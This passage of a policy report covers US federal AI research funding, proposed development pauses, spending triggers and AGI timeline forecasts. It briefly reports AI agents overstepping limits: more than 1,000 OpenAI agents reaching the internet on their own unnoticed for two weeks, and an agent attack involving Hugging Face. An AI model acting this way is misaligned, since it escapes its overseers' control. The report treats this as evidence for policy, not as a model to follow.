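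Others in the industry have moved toward similar positions. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

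### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to write a development pause into law. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an episode in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards and had done little to honour those promises.

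The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. AI that did most work as well as people would very likely meet that test, so the bill would in effect ban AGI, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants Congress to fund.

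The ban would also extend to systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, since the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. The new department could also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let some models return in a weaker form.

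The bill would cover some federally funded research. According to Reason, it bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, so a university that used a federal grant to build one would break the law. The agency that made the grant might not, because courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the text shows otherwise. Most federal AI work, such as managing biomedical data, involves nothing close to the six traits. The Genesis Mission is more exposed because it relies partly on models from AI companies and could lose access to any that the ban covered.

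Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed it, though safety groups are not united behind it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Casar has since suggested a shorter bill targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

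### Calls to halt

The 2023 letter that Marcus signed called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if companies did not agree to the pause quickly. In 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories.

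A bill from March 2026 would ban construction of new AI data centres. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. A sceptic worried about overbuilding could support the same ban without sharing the fears expressed in either document.

Lifland, a forecaster at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks a short domestic slowdown would not be enough.

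The mathematician Olle Häggström pictures a driver travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He thinks the driver should stop.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would be bound | Federally funded research |
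|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | Outside, and likely to grow |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release of models that fail safety tests | Developers above a compute threshold | Outside, unless it produced a model that large |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | Frontier companies, later other countries | Outside |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training or release that is too risky, and early use of new models to build stronger ones | Frontier companies | Almost all outside |
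| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that matches or exceeds people, AI with precursor traits, and other advanced AI until rules exist | Any person or entity | Partly inside, including grants for banned systems |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, if governments agreed | Inside only if it aimed at superintelligence |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | The United States first, others by agreement | Work on stronger AI probably inside |

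Most of the entries on federal research are inferred from whom each proposal would bind, because apart from the bill's ban on funding, the proposals are about AI systems and the companies that build them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while start-ups and businesses with many small custom models cannot.

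The compute threshold in Amodei's June proposal would partly address this by exempting most small models. But people can download small models and strip out their safeguards, a risk that VandeHei and Allen raise in reply to Sacks. The threshold also wouldn't help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, the competitor that established companies have most reason to fear. The government could reduce that newcomer's costs by paying for the tests itself.

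Some people who want regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Amodei has written that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may help persuade rivals to join, but it also means a uniform slowdown could preserve the leaders' positions. These concerns are good reasons for someone other than the companies to write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

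President Trump objects that AI is a race. In September he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control it. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

### Public money for safety

Several of the safety proposals would need public money, though their supporters rarely say how much. The July signatories asked for government support without naming a sum. Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department that would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but their announcement gives no budget. The public cost of Amodei's June plan would depend on who did the testing, because private evaluators could charge the companies.

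Some of this would be regulation, which doesn't count as research spending. But inspectors would need reliable tests, and the science behind those tests is immature. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but he expects disputed judgement calls because of "the current state of the science of risk assessment". A freeze on federal research would make it harder to improve that science just as officials began to depend on it. People who want a development pause therefore have good reason to oppose an across-the-board pause in research spending.

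People who expect AGI soon have good reason to oppose a race programme that pays companies to build it sooner, and sceptics would reject the programme as a waste of money. Both groups support research into AI's risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor would study how people misuse AI now, while Lifland is more concerned with how to control systems that don't exist yet.

Agencies could expand both kinds of work without raising total spending by moving money from research that makes AI more capable. The official AI totals don't list safety research separately, so Congress could not tell from them whether agencies had done this.

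## The case for steady funding with set points for raising or cutting it

Webster thinks the United States should follow the marathoners for now, rather than surge or pause spending. He argues that AI is already a powerful tool and will very likely become more capable, so holding back as the sceptics would is too risky. He found an all-out sprint hard to justify because AGI looked unlikely in the near term. On a middle course, he argues, the government can raise or cut spending as events unfold, which limits both overreach and underinvestment.

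Of Webster's claims, the one about AGI has weakened the most since he made it in August 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts have moved earlier. METR's November estimate for Anthropic's models also points to an earlier arrival, though neither source proves that AGI is near.

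The argument can still hold despite that, because a flexible policy is supposed to change when timelines do. But Webster asks policymakers to adjust to the latest developments without saying which developments matter, how much spending should change or which official would decide. His clearest advice about research is to protect access to skilled AI workers, from home and abroad, and keep leading universities well funded in every case. He also suggests two hedges. Investing in other technologies, such as quantum computing, would limit the harm if the country overbuilt AI. Laying the groundwork for a huge data centre campus aimed at AGI would make a later sprint quicker.

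### Eight possible futures

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, offer a fuller planning method in their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or will progress level off for a long time? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate? With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, with different implications for research spending.

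| Superintelligence | Copying | China | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Possibly a mobilisation like the Manhattan Project |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | High enough to reach superintelligence, without a mobilisation |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | High, with new defences to match each advance |
| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Unsettled, because holding back is more attractive but still risky |
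| No | Hard | Racing | Important and long-term, but below emergency levels |
| No | Hard | Not racing | No level given; safety and widely shared gains are the focus |
| No | Easy | Racing | Enough to innovate at least as fast as China |
| No | Easy | Not racing | A weaker security case for public money |

Only one of the eight worlds might call for a Manhattan-style project, but the worlds aren't equally likely and the essay gives no odds for them. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how the policy would perform in the most dangerous of the others. They also want officials to know which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do damage if their main assumption proved false. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would watch for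 signs that one was becoming more likely.

A steady research budget does well on these tests. Sullivan and Feldman count basic research, including work on new approaches to AI, among the things that most versions of the future require. Steady funding also keeps research teams in place, so it is easy to expand later. A Manhattan-style project does worse because much of its value depends on three conditions holding together, namely that superintelligence is possible, that it is hard to copy, and that China is racing to build it.

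The method is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. The essay gives no budget figures, and it divides its eight worlds mainly by whether AI reaches superintelligence, a much higher bar than AGI. AI that does most work as well as people do could arrive in any of those worlds, since progress might reach that level and then stall. Sullivan and Feldman also suspect that officials' public statements influence companies and investors more than a "slow-to-deploy congressional appropriation" would. If they are right, the research budget is a weak tool for steering the industry, though it may serve other purposes.

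### What should wait for evidence

RAND's review comes closer to a rule for spending. As an experiment in working with AI, three language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The chapter on strategy starts with a common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If the government prepares in the 2020s and such AI doesn't arrive until 2050, it will only have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that would be useful anyway.

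Sarma and colleagues also give counterarguments. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can hold back useful research, a loss nobody will be able to measure. Taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

The argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much supports inexpensive measures that would be useful however AI develops, such as a testing centre that costs tens of millions of dollars a year. It gives little support to a $100 billion race programme, which would waste a great deal of money if it proved to be a mistake.

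Sarma and colleagues then sort policies by what should prompt a change in them:

- Security and safety measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before a company releases it. Officials should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and changes in wages, provided the government builds the means of delivering it beforehand.
- Support for research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines. Research programmes take years to mature, and stopping and starting them is costly.

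If RAND is right, neither a dramatic advance in AI nor a disappointing year is a reason to cut ordinary research grants. Set points would then apply mainly to a smaller, adjustable part of the budget that pays for testing, security and safety research, on top of a steady base. The Energy Department's AI supercomputers are harder to classify. RAND puts computing infrastructure in the steady base because it takes so long to buy and build, but the sceptics' fear of waste applies to it.

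The argument for continuity would support a steady $12.6 billion a year just as well as a steady $4.2 billion, so Congress needs another basis for choosing the amount.

### Two triggers and the evidence so far

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that prompts a change of policy. RAND's review suggests two triggers, which are AI completing several-week software engineering projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either happens, officials should revise plans that assume a long timeline.

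AI appears close to finishing multi-week projects alone, and may already be able to when the project is clearly specified. METR data cited in an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) show that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, going from one-week projects to four-week projects would take two doublings, or about 14 months. METR's more recent estimate suggests that Anthropic's models could get there sooner.

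The IFP report also describes an open-ended AI safety project in which models had to propose and test their own hypotheses. Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This result is impressive, but it comes from one project that lasted about a week. A usable trigger would also have to specify how often the AI must succeed and how much help it may have.

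Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends on what is counted. AI probably writes at least half of the code at the leading companies. IFP finds signs that AI is also improving fast at deciding which experiments are worth running, but the evidence for this is less clear. The companies expect much more automation. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously, and OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. METR's simple forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would put the halfway point earlier.

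The effect on the speed of progress is also uncertain. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster improvement with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR has since linked an acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. The companies hold the best data and mostly choose what to disclose. Until they report it in a standard form, officials can't reliably tell whether the 50% trigger has been reached.

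Both triggers indicate shorter timelines. A policy that can also cut spending needs signs of longer timelines, and RAND's list of indicators includes some. For example, companies might use far more computing power for training without getting better models, or AI might spread widely without raising national productivity. Under RAND's advice about continuity, those signs would justify cancelling a crash programme to build AGI but not cutting university grants.

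### Preparations worth paying for now

IFP made the 23 recommendations in its report in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so they looked for measures the country would have little cause to regret either way. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the policy that would have been best given how things turn out.

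They set five tests. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

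Most of these tests are about regulation. The third matters most for a research budget, and the recommendations with a stated cost mostly do well on it.

| Recommendation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | At least $84 million a year |
| Early-warning system for new pathogens | $80 million a year |
| Highly secure data centre for sensitive AI models | $37–50 million for a first version, $277–345 million for a large one |
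| Computing cluster for testing verification tools | Perhaps tens of millions, with hardware donated by industry |
| National Science Foundation research on verification | A share of $1.5 billion already allocated over ten years to its X-Labs programme |

The two annual items add up to $164 million, about 4% of what agencies had for AI research in 2025. If the government also paid for the large secure data centre in a single year, at the top of the estimated range, the total would be $509 million, or 12%. Much of this wouldn't count as AI research. Money for the pathogen system, for instance, would go to genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, clinics and wastewater, which would also be useful against a natural pandemic.

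Verification is a good example of research that companies have little reason to fund alone. It lets rivals confirm how each other's AI chips are being used without seeing sensitive work. For example, a power meter might show whether a data centre is training a new model or running a finished one, although the operator might disguise the difference. Any agreement to slow AI development would probably need such tools, yet by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them, so a few million dollars could make a real difference.

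Some people would dispute that all 23 recommendations are low-regret. They include tightening controls on chip exports to China and expanding a $2.5 billion federal programme that supports new power lines. Someone who doubts that the United States is in a race with China could easily regret the export controls.

### The testing centre's budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be central to any policy based on triggers, because somebody has to judge when AI has reached one. Congress gave it little money for 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, the agreement behind that year's funding bill allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand AI work through CAISI, out of at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

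The administration asked to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials. It would use the money to test commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study leading Chinese models, and assess how fast AI is progressing.

IFP's minimum of $84 million, three times the request and more than seven times the current budget, would pay for 184 staff. IFP wants some of them to work inside the leading AI companies, and wants the centre to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. The money would also let the centre contract with companies to support safety research, for instance by subsidising computing for their alignment teams. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year, so the idea also has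 support on the right.

Alongside the proposed increase for the centre, the 2027 request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, about 14%, and the House version would cut them slightly further. IFP considers the technical expertise in those laboratories one advantage of housing the centre at NIST, so the centre could gain money but lose some of the people it relies on.

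### How the money could move

None of these sources contains a complete budget plan, but their ideas can be combined. Congress would fund a steady base of research for several years. The testing centre would report on agreed indicators every few months, since RAND thinks annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s. When an indicator reached its set point, the White House would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to review the evidence and choose among plans that officials had already written. Agencies would then shift money without waiting for the next annual budget.

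Congress has several tools that would allow this, including multi-year funding. Agencies often have only one fiscal year to commit their funds, but Congress can give them longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) would let the International Trade Administration keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. A research agency with similar terms could hold some money back until it had better evidence.

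Transfer authority lets an agency move money from one account to another, and reprogramming moves it within an account. The committee's draft transport bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026), would let the department move money from most of its operating agencies into its public affairs office. Such powers come with conditions. The *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers the National Institutes of Health, requires agencies to justify any proposed shift in detail and to file an operating plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law, showing Congress what changed. These steps take time, but far less than passing a new law.

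A reserve fund holds money that an agency can spend only after a specified event. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has one for outbreaks of infectious disease. An AI reserve could release money for testing and security once models showed a specified dangerous ability.

Staged awards need no further decision from Congress. The Genesis Mission's awards have two phases, so the Energy Department can drop weak projects before they become expensive. Prizes go further by paying only for results. IFP points out that a 2010 law lets agencies run prize competitions, including with private money.

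The ordinary budget process makes all this difficult. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal described NIST dealing with three budgets at once. The executive branch was still reviewing the agency's 2026 spending plan, Congress was working on the 2027 budget, and the administration was starting on 2028. If a breakthrough that month had convinced officials to double a programme, the first budget they could have drafted in response would have started in October 2027, because most of the 2026 budget year had gone and the 2027 request was already with Congress.

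Congress then adds its own delays. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund. Stopgap bills usually bar agencies from starting new programmes, and any reserve fund or transfer power written into the 2027 bills won't exist until those bills pass. Under the House plan, CAISI's funding would stay near $11 million until at least 19 March unless lawmakers made an exception.

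Flexibility also carries a risk, because a power that lets an agency respond to an AI breakthrough could let it take money from a programme that Congress wanted to protect. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the Stand Up for Science Foundation warned that without stronger guardrails the administration could shrink, delay or redirect civilian research money. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the power narrowly, so that money could move into testing and safety research but not out of university grants.

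### Would anyone act in time?

Triggers may come too late for the government to hire the people it needs if they wait until AI can complete multi-week projects alone. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months. Under the House plan, stopgap funding would hold budgets at old levels for more than five months of fiscal 2027.

The best reply is to pay in advance for what takes longest to put in place, such as expert staff and secure computing, and to use triggers only for decisions that can take effect within weeks. This works reasonably well if AGI is five or more years away. If it is one or two years away, Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready.

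Policymakers might also fail to act when a trigger is reached. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and RAND's review finds that policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. The review's summary calls for concrete triggers, but its chapter on strategy warns against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". Thresholds are hard to set in advance, people dispute them when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances.

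IFP is also cautious. If one of its thresholds were crossed, officials would only consider moving resources away from risky research. Its example thresholds are deliberately loose. One is an incident in which a misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm. IFP doesn't specify the amount, and whether the OpenAI agents' attack involving Hugging Face would qualify depends entirely on it.

People would also disagree about whether reaching a set point should raise or cut funding. If AI automated half of AI research, someone who favors acceleration would want to speed up, while a safety advocate would want to slow down. Congress could avoid part of this disagreement by automatically releasing money only for work both would support, such as testing and security, and voting on the rest. Even so, this is the hardest objection to answer. One of RAND's two triggers is close and may already have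 been reached, but the 2027 budget is moving no faster than usual.

Finally, critics could say that a middle course is just a failure to decide. Congress produces a flat budget when it can't agree, and for the first year that looks the same as a deliberate policy of steady funding. Under a deliberate policy, however, officials have chosen indicators, set dates for reviewing them, written plans and set money aside.

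By that standard, the United States isn't following a middle course now. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science, while the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A laboratory that depends on stopgap funding may not know its budget beyond March, so it can't hire for a four-year project as easily as it could with steady funding.

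## How soon AGI may arrive, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

Published forecasts for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 into the next century. Some of that range reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the question. If Congress wants to adjust research spending according to timelines, it has to decide how much weight to give each forecast.

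### Surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. When researchers were asked instead about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116.

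These answers don't fit together. Machines that outperform people at every task can do all the tasks in any job, so the two dates should be close, but 2047 and 2116 are 69 years apart. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. That can't fully explain the difference, because the survey asked when jobs would become automatable, which could happen long before anyone automates them. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, so a planner could take either date from this survey, depending on which question they used.

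Both questions set a higher bar than AGI, which only has to do most valuable work as well as people. The answers also predate most of the progress described below. A later survey, from 2024, is itself now two years old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers that survey, and its title sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a narrower question about when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median answer was 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the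 public. This question is much easier to settle than one about AGI, but AI could reach that success rate and still be a long way from doing most jobs.

### Crowds, computing power and trend lines

On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Crowd forecasts react to news faster than surveys do. But Metaculus has to define AGI with a test that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues note that its test is easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which makes the forecast date earlier.

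Models based on computing power start from an estimate of how much computation it would take to match a human brain, then project when AI developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put AGI at around 2050, and an update with newer trends gives about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and small changes to such assumptions can move the forecast by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation is enough to produce AGI.

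Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend forward, such as growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. It works well until the trend changes. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, combines extrapolation with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

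Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In that member's version of the group's model, the speed-up that the group now believes has happened had less than a 4% chance. The group hasn't settled on an explanation for the miss, so the dates from its revised model deserve some caution.

| Forecast | When made | What would arrive | Date |
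|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by an easier test than most | Median about 2033 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

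### Eighteen months of predictions, scored

No AGI forecast can yet be checked in a way that would settle who is right, but many shorter-term forecasts can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd.

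| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% success on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
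| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 4% of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| An unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems solved by about 2054 | AI researchers, late 2024 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

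The heads of AI companies were the main group that expected progress too soon, though only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, also ran slightly ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 months.

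This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will improve slowly. But Todd chose which predictions to score, and most of them are about test results and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

A good forecasting record over 18 months also doesn't prove much about AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had come to expect AGI sooner, and that none looked especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor show that it will.

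### The evidence for a short timeline

METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take an expert 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a one-in-five chance of passing 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction already looked much too conservative.

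Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had changed its task set by then, so the comparison with January is rough, but a 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's range. At that doubling rate, AI would reach four-week projects around the middle of 2027, in about half the time the older trend would take.

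A 50% success rate is low for an employee. In spring 2026, METR's best estimate was that AI could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours with 50% success, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used 1.5 hours as the current figure for 80% success. A company that can't easily check the AI's work would care more about the 80% figure.

AI has exceeded expectations most in research mathematics. The survey's median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea, and had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it can only repeat what people already know.

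The third piece of evidence, and the one that most influenced the AI Futures Project's new dates, is that AI appears to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. For the assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

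The calculation behind it compares growth in a combined benchmark score before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland's group calculates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

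Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them properly. Those conclusions are the largest single reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027.

A large increase in code also may not bring an equal increase in research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on things AI can't speed up, such as deciding which experiments to run. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would get at most twice as much done. Commenters raised this kind of bottleneck in response to an analysis of Anthropic's output by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. His colleagues there disagree about the right assumptions. The bottleneck would disappear if AI learned to choose good experiments as well as run them.

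### The evidence for slower change

METR tested some of that judgement in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it added longer, more open-ended tasks. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

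In a test closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. However, two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

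The two leading models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. A forecast extrapolated from the benchmark scores would miss that difference. Epoch is a small organisation that does an unusual amount of research, so its results may not carry over to accounting or customer service. Still, many valuable jobs involve judging what matters, and the models' failures at this are direct evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

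A plausible reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* likewise objects to treating a measurement of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general.

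Slow economic change is weaker evidence against early AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. AGI could therefore arrive in 2030 without having a major effect on jobs until 2045. The delays may be shorter than the decades factories took to adapt to electricity, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for instance, reached 100 million users in two months.

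### Worn-out tests and self-fulfilling forecasts

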